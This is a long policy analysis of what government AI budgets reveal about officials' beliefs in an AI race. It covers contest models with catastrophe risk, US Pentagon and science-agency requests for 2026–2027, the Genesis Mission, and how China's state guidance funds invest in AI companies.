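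In this model, hostile rivals accept more risk to move faster. A government could do the same by letting its companies take fewer precautions, and this would not appear in its budget.

The danger of such a powerful AI can also be a reason not to race. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to overpower every military would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, so anyone who believes in the prize should also accept this risk. They think informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to.

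*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models this choice for two states, assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they fear it somewhat less, each may pause only if it trusts the other, or the leading state may pause while the other races to overtake it. If they fear losing more than catastrophe, both race, which is most likely when neither is ahead.

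*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is less hopeful. If a catastrophe would hurt everyone equally, whoever caused it, then a state bears the same cost whether it comes first or second. That cost cancels out when the state compares the two outcomes, so rivals may rush ahead even though they expect to be worse off. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that, above a critical market size, companies race to AGI even though its expected value is negative.

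The disagreement is largely about whether one side's restraint makes a catastrophe less likely. Restraint achieves little if the rival will build the same dangerous system anyway, but it could be worth more than winning if it would slow both sides down. Either way, a big budget doesn't show that a government thinks the race is a good idea, and a small one may be due to fear of the technology.

A government that fears AI should at least be spending on safety. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. A government that spends little on either speeding up AI development or making it safe probably does not believe that AI is about to become so powerful, unless it thinks money would help with neither.

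### What a budget can and cannot reveal

The table shows what p would make it rational for a government to spend $20 billion. The base case is a prize worth $50 trillion, one equally keen rival, no help from companies and no further spending. Each other row changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Implied p |
|---|---|
| Base case | 0.16% |
| The rival values the prize a tenth as much | 0.48% |
| Effort matters a fifth as much | 0.8% |
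| The prize is worth $10 trillion | 0.8% |
| Companies on the same side add $105 billion | 1% |
| The government spends $20 billion every year for ten years | 1.6% |

The row on effort uses a version of Tullock's model in Corchón's survey that raises each side's effort to a power, ε, before comparing the sides. The power ranges from 0, where money makes no difference to who wins, to 1, which gives the ordinary contest. Equal rivals spend ε times as much as in the ordinary contest, so with ε at 0.2 they spend V/20 each. A low ε could be realistic if talent or electricity limits progress more than money does. Combining an ε of 0.2 with ten years of spending raises p to 8%, fifty times the base case.

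Spending may rise faster than the value of the prize. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a noisy contest in which each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and spending rises with the square of the prize's value. In such a contest, a government that spends a quarter as much as another may value the prize half as much.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, runs a similar inference for AI companies. Gan assumes that three racing labs devote half of their computing power to research, and works out how strongly the race must reward speed to make this worthwhile. The takeoff, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, takes 18 months in the race but would take 69 months under a common rule chosen to serve the labs' joint interests, so most of the haste comes from the race.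 These numbers rest on an illustrative scenario, though, and if the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, no reward for speed, however strong, explains the behaviour Gan assumed.

So we can't infer how strongly a government believes in the prize from the size of its budget alone, but we can rule out some combinations of beliefs. A government that spends $20 billion in total can't consistently believe that a $50 trillion prize is 10% likely, that a rival wants it just as much, that spending more would improve its own chances and that its companies are doing too little, unless it has some other reason to hold back, such as fear of a catastrophe.

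Changes in spending may be more informative than levels. If two equal rivals both come to think the prize is ten times as likely, each side's total effort should rise tenfold, whatever W and ε are. But spending could also rise because governments want jobs, better public services or returns on their shares.

All these formulas concern the total effort over the whole contest, while a budget covers one year. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the competition between the United States and China as a series of interactions. In such a contest, a state might sensibly start small and spend more as the prize looks closer, so an early budget can greatly understate the total effort. NSCAI's plan to double non-defence research spending every year followed this pattern, with $2 billion in fiscal 2022 and 31 times as much, $62 billion, over the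 five years to fiscal 2026.

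## What has the US government asked for and spent on AI?

Until 2026, the US government's visible spending on AI was a few billion dollars a year. The Pentagon then asked for $58.5 billion for AI and command networks in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Nearly four fifths of that money depended on a special budget bill, which leading Republicans had given up on by late November.

### Research budgets and public awards

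The main official series, in the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), covers only research. It lists AI research by agency and separates the Pentagon, including its research agency DARPA, from other agencies.

| Fiscal year | Non-defence ($ billion) | Pentagon ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
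| 2024, actual | 3.11 | 0.81 | 3.91 |
| 2025, estimated | 3.34 | 0.85 | 4.19 |
| 2026, requested | 2.19 | 0.64 | 2.82 |

Only about half of the non-defence money, $1.60 billion in 2025, goes to research whose main subject is AI.

For 2026, the Trump administration requested a third less for AI than the 2025 estimate, with most of the cut falling on the science agencies. The National Science and Technology Council says its 2026 figures are lower across most areas of computing research because agencies tend to spend more than the president requests in high-priority areas, and because they are looking for savings. The first reason can't explain much of the drop in AI, because the president's 2025 request of $3.32 billion was almost the same as the estimate based on what Congress enacted. The 2026 request was about a fifteenth of the $32 billion that NSCAI had hoped to see that year, though Congress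 may have granted more than the president requested.

Stanford HAI's count is broader because it includes contracts and grants for any AI purpose. The chart in *Policy and Governance* (2026) shows the running total rising sharply after 2020, to $20.4 billion in 2024. Adding its $5.9 billion for 2024 alone to the $3.9 billion of research in the same year would count many research grants twice.

### The Pentagon before 2027

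Public records show a small military AI effort before 2027. The Pentagon's AI research came to about $0.85 billion in 2025, and the 2026 request would have cut that amount by a quarter.

The Pentagon's contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are capped at $200 million each, or $800 million at most. That is more than the roughly $600 million of Pentagon AI contracts that Stanford HAI found for 2024, but only 0.3% of private AI investment in the United States in 2025. The Pentagon also runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its whole workforce access to commercial models. In both cases, the Pentagon is mainly buying technology that the companies also sell to others. A government could do this because it thinks AI is useful, without any view on whether AI will bring lasting dominance.

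The reconciliation law that Congress passed in 2025 gave the Pentagon a much larger sum, $153.3 billion, nearly all of it planned for fiscal 2026. But this money was for programmes across the military, including a national missile shield called Golden Dome. The law matters here mostly as a precedent. It showed that the administration could raise a great deal of defence money outside the yearly appropriations, and that such money can take a long time to use. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* reports that the Pentagon had obligated only half of the funds almost a year after the law passed.

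Nobody outside the Pentagon can say exactly what it spends on AI, even excluding secret programmes. Lackey (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, explains that the military buys most of its AI software for commanders from operations and maintenance accounts. These accounts also pay for training and repairs, so a command may have to cancel an exercise to afford AI software. The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has drained them. Lackey's company, Onebrief, sells AI planning software to the military and would gain from the extra funding he wants, but his description of the accounts helps explain why the totals are so rough. Poor bookkeeping also makes the totals less reliable, and the Pentagon failed its ninth audit in November 2026.

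### The $58.5 billion request

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, published its 2027 budget request in April 2026. It asked for $1.45 trillion, 44% more than in 2026. Of this, $58.5 billion (4%) was for AI and command networks. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) divides that amount as follows.

| Purpose | $ billion |
|---|---|
| A "sovereign AI Arsenal" of data centres and chips | 46.0 |
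| Building AI into existing equipment, systems and office work | 6.8 |
| Two systems that help commanders find and strike targets | 2.3 |
| Research on AI methods | 2.2 |
| Not itemised | 1.2 |

Some reports give a smaller figure for the arsenal because "AI Arsenal" sometimes means the whole $46 billion programme and sometimes only the largest of its three budget lines. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*, for example, describes a $29.5 billion plan. The table in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists that $29.5 billion for the Office of the Secretary to buy equipment. The other two lines would give the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, $4.2 billion for equipment and $12.3 billion for operations.

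The Pentagon would use the $29.5 billion to build data centres at several sites and fill them with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. The centres would be hardened against attack and cleared for secret work. The wider programme also includes regional computing centres in the United States and abroad, some next to military headquarters, and computers in containers that troops could take into the field. Some of the money would go to facilities that contractors own and run.

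The $46 billion is a one-year request, but it would pay for several years of work, and the Pentagon doesn't specify how many. Spread over five years, it would come to $9.2 billion a year, still more than the entire government's AI contracts and grants in 2024.

Parts of the justification sound like a bid for a decisive advantage. The Department of War wants the arsenal "to win the AI arms race" and promises "a permanent strategic advantage" for the military and the intelligence agencies. If officials meant this literally, they were claiming permanent dominance and backing the claim with a specific sum of money.

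The rest of the justification is more ordinary. Military offices have been buying separate clusters of GPUs as they need them, which the Department of War calls inefficient and "fiscally unsustainable". Buying centrally would avoid duplication and get better prices. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would help spread AI across the federal government. These are good reasons for a large organisation to own data centres, and they would hold even if AI stopped improving.

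The budget documents don't mention AGI or superintelligence when describing the arsenal. They list a "strategic training core", so the Pentagon may want to train or adapt its own models. But the same budget pays for access to the newest models from American companies, and the arsenal could just be a secure place to run them. The $46 billion request can't be based on the Pentagon AGI committee's report on what funding AGI would need, because that report was not due until nine months after the request came out.

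### Drones are a separate request

The Pentagon also asked for about $74 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems and for defences against them. This request is easy to confuse with the AI request, partly because the budget documents contain several similar numbers. The $53.6 billion "Drone Dominance" programme covers both drones and counter-drone weapons and is funded entirely with mandatory money. The $54.0 billion total for autonomous systems excludes counter-drone weapons but includes money from the regular budget.

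| $ billion | Drone Dominance (mandatory) | Regular request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | 39.2 | 14.8 | 54.0 |
| Defences against drones | 14.4 | 6.2 | 20.6 |
| Total | 53.6 | 21.0 | 74.6 |

The slides in the Department of War's *Budget Overview* (2026) also give a figure of $20.6 billion, but for autonomous systems outside Drone Dominance. Their total is almost the same, at just over $74 billion.

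Little of the Drone Dominance money is for the kind of AI that is claimed to bring decisive advantage. The largest part, $16.9 billion, would buy unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. Another $13.5 billion would pay for ways to supply them under attack, including thousands of containers. The part closest to AI, $4.5 billion, would pay for software, interfaces and testing to let unmanned systems work together. The Pentagon says it is applying lessons from recent wars, in which cheap drones mattered a lot. A government might want all of this for a temporary military edge, or just to keep up.

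The two requests total about $133 billion, but calling that an AI budget would be misleading. Most of the $74 billion would pay for drones, systems to shoot them down and the people who operate them.

### How Congress treated the request

All $46 billion for the arsenal and all the funding for Drone Dominance were in the mandatory part of the request, which totaled $350 billion. The Pentagon assumed in its budget that Congress would provide this money by passing another reconciliation bill. Reconciliation lets a party with a narrow Senate majority pass a budget bill without votes from the other party, but the majority has to stay united.

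The mandatory request also included $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence", whose details are classified, and $500 million for a set of fast-moving AI projects. Only $9.6 billion of the $58.5 billion AI request was in the regular budget if that total includes both items, or $12.5 billion if it includes neither.

The plan was in trouble within two months. In June, *'A terrible risk'* (Novelly, 2026) reported that Senate appropriators were playing down the chances of another defence reconciliation bill. House appropriators released a $1 trillion defence bill (Insinna, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*, 2026), which was close to the regular request but far below the full $1.45 trillion. Later that month, they added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centres on military bases (Picon, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*, 2026).

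The White House could have sought some of the AI money in the emergency request it sent Congress on 24 June. It asked for $87.6 billion, of which $67.1 billion was for defence, including $21 billion to replace munitions and $17.3 billion for operating costs. Lackey found no dedicated money for AI software, although the president had issued two directives that month ordering agencies to adopt AI quickly. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", with no breakdown. The omission is only weak evidence about priorities, because a data-centre programme would not normally belong in a wartime emergency request.

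By November, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, was saying that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) reports his view that any bill would have to be much smaller and cover the shortfall in the defence budget left by Venezuela and Iran. Such a bill would pay for wars and leave little room for a new AI programme.

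### What the Senate rescued

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills for the year on 16 November. The defence bill moved nearly $69 billion of the mandatory request into the regular budget, according to the committee's *Defense, 2027*. The table compares what the Pentagon requested through reconciliation with what the committee says it moved or added.

| Item | Mandatory request ($ billion) | In the Senate's regular bill ($ billion) |
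|---|---|---|
| Multi-year munitions contracts | 43.4 | 40.6 |
| Golden Dome | 17.5 | 9.4 |
| F-35 fighter | 13.0 | 5.7 |
| Drone Dominance | 53.6 | 3.0 for the group in charge of it, plus 2.0 for a counter-drone task force |
| AI arsenal | 46.0 | No more than roughly 10 |

The last figure is an upper limit calculated from the others. Munitions, Golden Dome, the F-35 and the drone group add up to almost $59 billion, which leaves about $10 billion of the $69 billion for everything else, including critical minerals, barracks and the arsenal. The limit is approximate because some of the munitions money may not have come from the mandatory request. Still, most of the arsenal can't have survived, though these totals don't show whether a smaller part did.

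The Senate Appropriations Committee, in its explanatory statement, singles out munitions, drones, missile defence, new weapons platforms, nuclear and other strategic forces, shipbuilding, readiness and alliances for extra money. The list, which is not meant to be complete, does not include AI computing.

The committee's bill totals about $1.07 trillion, almost exactly the same as the president's regular request. The committee added $92 billion in its chosen areas, so it must have cut about as much from others. To fund the arsenal in full, it would have had to cut another $46 billion or exceed that total.

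The senators objected mainly to using one-off money for permanent needs. They called paying for multi-year munitions contracts this way "at best, a contradiction in terms". They also pointed out that Congress often starts the year on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps regular programmes running. Programmes funded through reconciliation don't get this protection. *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the committee warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the missile shield, even as it cut the president's request for the project.

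None of this was law when winter began. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was a draft that committee members could amend, and the two chambers still had to agree on a final version. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported that on 19 November the Pentagon was operating under a continuing resolution. Golden Dome could continue with money from the 2025 law, but the arsenal was a new programme that needed funding from a bill that did not exist. In December, Republicans had only a few weeks left to pass such a bill alone, because Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

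### Did the request show belief or low priority?

The request can be read as the first sign that the US government was ready to spend in line with its rhetoric about AI. In a single year, the Pentagon asked for more than twice as much for AI computing as the whole government had awarded in AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, and it described the goal as a permanent advantage.

Officials may have considered the arsenal important even though they put it in the mandatory request. They put munitions there too, and the Department of War calls munitions one of the top priorities of its budget. They had also raised $153.3 billion through mandatory funding the year before, so the plan may have looked realistic in April. One-off money arguably suits data centres better than missiles, since a building needs to be paid for only once. It is less suited to the $12.3 billion for operations, or to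 chips that will need replacing after a few years.

By contrast, the Pentagon put nearly all of its $71.4 billion request for nuclear forces, including new submarines, bombers and missiles, in the regular budget. These are the weapons whose funding officials are least willing to risk. If they had thought that AI was about to matter more than nuclear weapons, they could have put at least the first year of funding for the arsenal in the regular budget and cut something else to make room. A year's delay would be very damaging in a race that a lead of months could decide.

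The arsenal didn't stand out within the mandatory request either. The Pentagon asked for slightly more for critical minerals ($48.7 billion), and for $35 billion to repair and build barracks and other facilities. The request looks more like a long list of things the military would buy with an extra $350 billion than a crash programme.

The White House and Congress may also have had different priorities. The White House wanted the arsenal but gave up nothing in its regular request to get it. The Senate committee had to make trade-offs and chose munitions, with good reason, since that year's fighting had shown how low American stocks were. A senator could believe that AI will eventually decide who dominates the world and still think the military needs interceptors first. That position would be hard to reconcile with believing that the decisive moment is only two or three years away.

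The contest model allows a rough comparison of the two readings. If the prize is worth $50 trillion and the government faces one equally keen rival and gets no help from companies, spending the full $58.5 billion would imply a belief that the prize has about a 0.5% chance of existing. Spending only the $9.6 billion to $12.5 billion that the Pentagon put in its regular budget would imply a chance of 0.1% or less.

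## Why does the US propose cutting its science agencies while saying it must win the AI race?

In the same budget that requested $58.5 billion for military AI, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 55%. In 2024, NSF funded more university research in computing than any other federal agency. The White House had sought a similar cut the year before, and Congress had refused. The administration says it is sparing AI from its cuts to science, but it would do so only in part, and most of the money it has announced for AI in science comes from existing budgets.

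### Requests and results

The table gives the sums in billions of dollars for NSF, the standards agency NIST, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Energy Department's Office of Science.

| Agency | 2026 request | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 3.9 | 8.75 | 3.96 |
| NIST | 0.83 | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| NIH | 27 to 30 | 47.5 | 41 |
| Office of Science | 7.1 | 8.4 | 7.1 |

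Most of the figures for the first three agencies appear in ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. *FY2027 Appropriations Update* (Villafranca, 2026) gives the $8.4 billion for the Office of Science. The Department of Energy uses a baseline of $8.24 billion, which makes the proposed 2027 cut 13% instead of 15%.

Congress settled these budgets for 2026 in January 2026. Higher Ed Dive reported that the bipartisan bills provided $188.3 billion for research across the government. That was 21.3% more than the White House had requested and 3.6% less than in 2025, so the White House must have requested a cut of about a fifth from 2025.

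For 2027, the House and Senate disagree with each other and with the president. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* puts NSF at $7 billion in the House bill and $8.83 billion in the Senate draft. The House committee passed its bill 32 to 28, along party lines, according to ASME's *House Appropriators Advance FY 2027 Research Agency Cuts*. House appropriators were more generous to the Office of Science, which would get $8.5 billion, slightly more than in 2026. They also rejected a 35% cut to NIH's environmental health institute and kept its budget level.

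The Senate draft would give NIST $1.1 billion, compared with about $1.2 billion in 2026 excluding one-off projects. The cut looks deeper against the full 2026 total because that included another $663 million for one-off projects chosen by Congress. The Senate committee published its bill covering NIH on 16 November. The Stand Up for Science Foundation finds that the Senate drafts keep most civilian research close to 2026 levels.

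In early December, none of these bills was law. The agencies were running on a stopgap funding measure that expires on 11 December (Smith, 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*).

### What "protecting AI" amounts to

In his 2027 budget, the president promises to maintain AI and quantum research "at key agencies", as quoted in Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget*. But the budget would cut both at NSF from their 2025 levels, to $655 million for AI and $231 million for quantum research, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). AI would lose less than other fields and would make up a sixth of the agency's much smaller budget.

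NIST's AI work would grow from $56 million to $73 million, while its quantum work would shrink from $90 million to $62 million. Nearly all the AI increase is for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests American and foreign models for their capabilities, weaknesses and security threats. CAISI's budget would more than double, to $27 million, which is less than a thousandth of what the Pentagon requested for its data centres. The spending is sensible for a government that thinks AI will decide the world order, because such a government would badly want to know how good its rivals' models are.

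The biggest addition is $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum at the Energy Department. The White House says the money would support "seven AI supercomputers" at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories. The American Institute of Physics names three new ones (Lux, Equinox and Solstice) and notes that the money would also pay for running costs, building upgrades and quantum computing. Congress granted the $1.2 billion for hydrogen projects in a 2021 infrastructure law, and the White House wants to move it to the new office. The House bill did not fund the office, according to Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026).

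### How much of the Genesis Mission is new money?

The new office would run the Genesis Mission, which Trump likened to the Manhattan Project. It is meant to connect the government's supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one AI platform, and to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, also invoked the Apollo programme. Unlike those two programmes, Genesis started without its own budget.

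Officials have since announced several large sums in connection with it.

| Announcement | $ million | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 reconciliation law, for scientific data and nuclear-security AI | 265 | New public money |
| Energy Department investments, December 2025 | 320 | Mostly the department's regular budget |
| Energy Department call for research teams, 2026 | 293 | Mostly the department's regular budget |
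| Request for AI supercomputers, 2027 | 1,200 | Hydrogen money from the 2021 law |
| White House pledge, July 2026 | 5,000 | Budgets of NSF, NASA and other agencies |
| Company contributions, October 2026 | 2,400 | Private, as AI tools and computing credits |

FedScoop reported the $320 million and the $293 million. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, explains that most Genesis funding comes from the Energy Department's ordinary appropriations, with some from the 2025 law. The rows may therefore overlap, so adding them up would be a mistake. The company contributions, which Wilkinson (2026) describes in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, are not public spending.

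The largest sum is the $5 billion pledge that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, announced to the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026. According to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, he said the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, counts 278 projects. Moving $5 billion could change what many scientists work on, but it does not increase what the government spends on science.

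The $265 million is the only sum in the table that is clearly both new public money and already law. The 2027 request would cut the annual budget of NSF alone by more than 12 times that amount.

Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has spent months asking Congress for more funding (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). He has also had to deny that his office is diverting research money to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The House committee supports Genesis but has asked what it will cost.

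The White House can press for extra money when it wants to. On 12 November 2026, it asked Congress for $30.1 billion to modernise air traffic control. Flights were grounded nationwide the next day, and by 17 November the White House had raised its request to $50.1 billion. Genesis has drawn grand comparisons for a year, but the White House has not requested money on that scale for it.

### Would cutting general science slow AI down?

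General science funding helps AI partly by training people. University grants pay for graduate students, some of whom AI companies recruit. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports that the Office of Science supports more than 22,000 researchers. NSF expects that its 2027 budget would let it fund 7% of the proposals it receives, down from 18%.

Public money has also paid for basic methods. In its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF credits its long support for AI research with "setting the stage for today's AI revolution". NSF is describing its own record, but the same document proposes cutting the agency by more than half. Cuts to NIH, which funds medical research, could also reduce AI research, because NIH's parent department supplies about 40% of federal AI grants by Stanford HAI's count.

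The science agencies' least visible contribution is measurement. Comparing AI models, or knowing whether one is safe enough to use, requires reliable tests, and NIST's job is to develop measurements that others can trust. CSIS gives the older example of atomic physics research, supported by NSF and NIST, that led to the atomic clock. The clock made GPS possible, and GPS now guides weapons. A budget office that funded only research with a clear military use might have rejected this research.

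Training and basic research take years to produce results. A doctoral student who starts in 2027 may not finish until 2032 or later. An official who expected superintelligence before then could consistently move money from both into chips, electricity and testing. But within its science budget, the White House proposed cutting about $13.5 billion from the four agencies in 2027 and adding only about $1.2 billion for AI at the Energy Department and NIST. It also sought $46 billion for military data centres, but outside the regular budget, so cutting NSF would not help to pay for them.

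Genesis's aim of doubling research productivity in ten years also fits a more modest view of AI. That is growth of about 7% a year, which would be a remarkable achievement for a research programme, but someone who expected superintelligence in the next few years would presumably aim higher.

### The administration's reasons

The White House says that past research spending was "unfocused" and "weighed down by woke ideology", and it puts AI and quantum technology first in its 2027 research priorities. On this view, a smaller budget aimed at the right subjects can do more for American leadership than a larger one spread across everything.

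The Energy Department's budget request is the best evidence that the US is actually shifting science money towards AI. It includes $7.1 billion for the Office of Science and $1.2 billion for the new AI office, a total of about $8.3 billion, which is close to what Congress granted in 2026. Biological and environmental research would lose more than half its funding, while the department's computing research would stay almost level.

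Some of the proposed cuts fit badly with the argument that the administration is only moving money from "woke" subjects to strategic ones. NSF's AI funding would fall along with the rest of its budget. CSIS finds that the 2027 request would also cut $3 billion from basic defence research and $1 billion from applied defence research, despite a huge increase for the Pentagon as a whole.

The charge of waste has some support at NIST, but not for the reason given in the budget, which is that NIST made awards for curricula that promote "a radical climate agenda". Of the proposed $993 million cut, $663 million comes from not repeating one-off projects chosen by Congress and $175 million from closing a programme that helps small manufacturers. The other cuts total about $155 million, which would hurt NIST but is far less than half its budget.

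Kratsios made a different complaint about NSF, telling the committee that fewer grants now go to groundbreaking or unconventional ideas. Even if he is right, a smaller budget might make this worse, because a panel that can fund one proposal in fourteen may well choose the safest. In 2021, NSF's then director testified that the agency was funding only half of the proposals that deserved support, which suggests that much of the research lost to a cut would be good.

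The administration also wants companies to pay for more research. CSIS accepts that American companies lead the world in research spending, but argues that they rarely have a reason to fund work driven only by curiosity. It expects a federal cut to shrink total research rather than move it to the private sector, because public money attracts private investment by making early ideas less risky. In one promising case, NSF reports that $135 million for nine regional innovation programmes brought in over $1.5 billion of matching commitments. But some of those commitments came from state and local governments, and some of the companies might have invested anyway.

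China's budget may be the critics' best evidence for anyone who takes the race with China seriously. CSIS reports that China recently overtook the United States in total research spending and raised its funding for basic science by 16.3%. The United States still spends more on basic research, but the White House has proposed cutting that spending while China increases its own, even though it worries about losing the US lead.

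### Whose priorities are these?

The president proposes the American science budget, but Congress decides it. For 2026, the president's request would have halved NSF's budget, while the appropriation cut it by 3%. Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers at the time, so party alone can't explain the difference. A contest model leaves out this kind of disagreement because it assumes that each state places one value on the prize and sets one budget.

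The House rejected the president's deepest proposed cuts to science, but it also left out his largest proposed addition for AI. Senators want more for NSF, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* justifies $8.8 billion for the agency partly by the need to stay at the forefront of AI and quantum science. The White House gives the same reason for spending $4 billion. Officials can evidently use AI leadership to justify either budget, so an official's support for that goal tells us little about how much they would spend.

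The White House may have expected Congress to refuse the cuts a second time, in which case the request was partly a message to supporters. But it has other ways to control science spending. NSF left $1 billion unspent in fiscal 2026, according to AIP's *THE WEEK OF OCT 5, 2026* (2026), more than a tenth of what Congress had granted. When lawmakers asked Kratsios in July about nearly $1 billion in delayed grants, he said he was not aware of the details and that NSF had to be "more deliberative". Trump had dismissed all 22 members of the agency's governing board in April, and a proposed rule would let political appointees, instead of scientific reviewers, choose which projects to fund.

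Even the enacted budget is therefore an imperfect guide to American policy. The Senate's 2027 draft would require NSF to announce its funding opportunities on time, which suggests that senators don't trust the agency to spend the money.

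## What do China's state funds and AI programmes amount to, and what do they aim at?

China's public spending on AI is harder to count than America's, partly because the Chinese state often buys shares in companies where the US government would award grants or contracts. The most quoted figure is that Chinese state funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, which uses a very broad definition of an AI company. That is nine times the $20.4 billion of US AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024, but the two totals cover different kinds of spending and different periods.

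### How a guidance fund works

A ministry, province or city sets up a guidance fund and announces a target size. It usually supplies 20% to 30% of the money from its own budget and seeks the rest from outside investors (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds*, 2021). A general partner, which may be a state company or a professional fund manager, chooses the investments. The other investors, called limited partners, supply capital and share the gains or losses. To attract them, the government sometimes gives up its own interest payments or promises to absorb their losses.

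Some funds buy shares in companies directly. Others buy stakes in smaller funds, which then invest in companies or in more funds. In January 2026, three of Shanghai's industry funds chose 17 such sub-funds, six of them for AI. They planned to put in 4.71 billion yuan ($677 million), and the combined size of the sub-funds was 22.89 billion yuan, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). A headline that gave the combined size as the city funds' contribution would report almost five times the actual amount.

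Much of the money in such headlines never reaches a company. By early 2020, China's 1,741 guidance funds had a combined target of 11 trillion yuan but had raised only 4.76 trillion ($672 billion). Wei also finds large gaps between targets and capital raised. Funds don't always invest the money they do raise. When national auditors checked a sample of provincial venture funds in 2018, one in six had never made an outside investment. Luong and colleagues quote a market research firm's complaint that many regions with few AI companies had set up AI funds, leaving managers to look for firms that barely qualified.

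Much of the outside money, which Chinese officials call "social capital", comes from state-owned companies and banks. The first national chip fund, for example, had no private investors in its first phase. Its largest shareholders were the Finance Ministry, an arm of the China Development Bank and the state tobacco company. Counting the full headline amount therefore exaggerates what the state spends, but counting only the government's own contribution leaves out a lot of state money.

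### Where the $184 billion comes from

Stanford HAI takes the estimate from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The researchers identified 1,863 government funds, mainly from two commercial databases, and matched them with company registration records, which list each firm's shareholders. The funds send 73% of their money through other funds, so the researchers traced shareholdings through up to four layers. This let them link more than 90% of the money to companies that produce goods or services.

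They then searched the business descriptions of 80 million registered firms for keywords, including "machine learning" and "facial recognition" but also "big data", "robotics" and "automation". The search could therefore count a company that installs conveyor belts, or one that merely lists AI among its activities. It found 1.4 million AI firms. China's industry ministry counts just over 6,600, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026).

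The state funds had invested in 9,623 of the 1.4 million firms. Even if every company in the ministry's count had received state money, about 3,000 of the firms that received the $184 billion would be missing from that count. Some of those may have closed since, but a good part of the money probably went to companies that few people would call AI companies.

The $184 billion averages $7.7 billion a year over 24 years. The funds' AI investments have grown steadily since 2015, so the figure for recent years must be higher. But even if all the money had been invested in the last ten years, the average would be about $18 billion a year. For comparison, US contracts and grants for AI, which give the government no shares, came to about $5.9 billion in 2024.

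An even larger figure, $912 billion for all industries, comes from the same study. Stanford HAI says the funds "deployed" this amount. Beraja and colleagues describe it in one place as what the funds invested over a decade and in another as the funds' total capital, some of which may be unspent.

### How the state funds choose

The government funds put 23% of their investment into AI companies, and private funds put in 21% of theirs. If Chinese officials had thought AI would decide the balance of world power, they would presumably have favoured it much more heavily than investors seeking profit did. But the data stop in 2023, so they can't show whether officials changed their minds after chatbots became popular.

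Government funds also spread their money more widely than private venture capital, which clusters on the rich coast. They are over-represented in poorer provinces relative to the number of AI firms there, and a larger share of the state money in those provinces comes from local government funds. This is a sensible way to develop a region's economy, but a government in a hurry to build the most advanced system would concentrate its money on the few strongest teams.

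Government funds also tend to back weaker firms. At the time of investment, AI firms chosen by private funds had produced, on average, three times as much software as those chosen by government funds. The state-backed firms then grew faster, increasing their software output by about 500% by the end of 2023, though their total output was still lower than the privately backed firms'. Beraja and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that the funds are simply wasteful or corrupt. But fast percentage growth is easier from a low base, and the software count doesn't measure demand for the products.

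Private investors seem to see state investment as a good sign. Of the AI firms that received both kinds of money, about 71% got the government's first. Private money was much more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the firm directly than when it had invested through another fund, which suggests that investors valued the government's choice more than its cash. They may have thought that officials were good at spotting talent, or that a company with official backing would have an easier time with regulators. The research doesn't settle which explanation is right or whether the funds' returns justify the cost.

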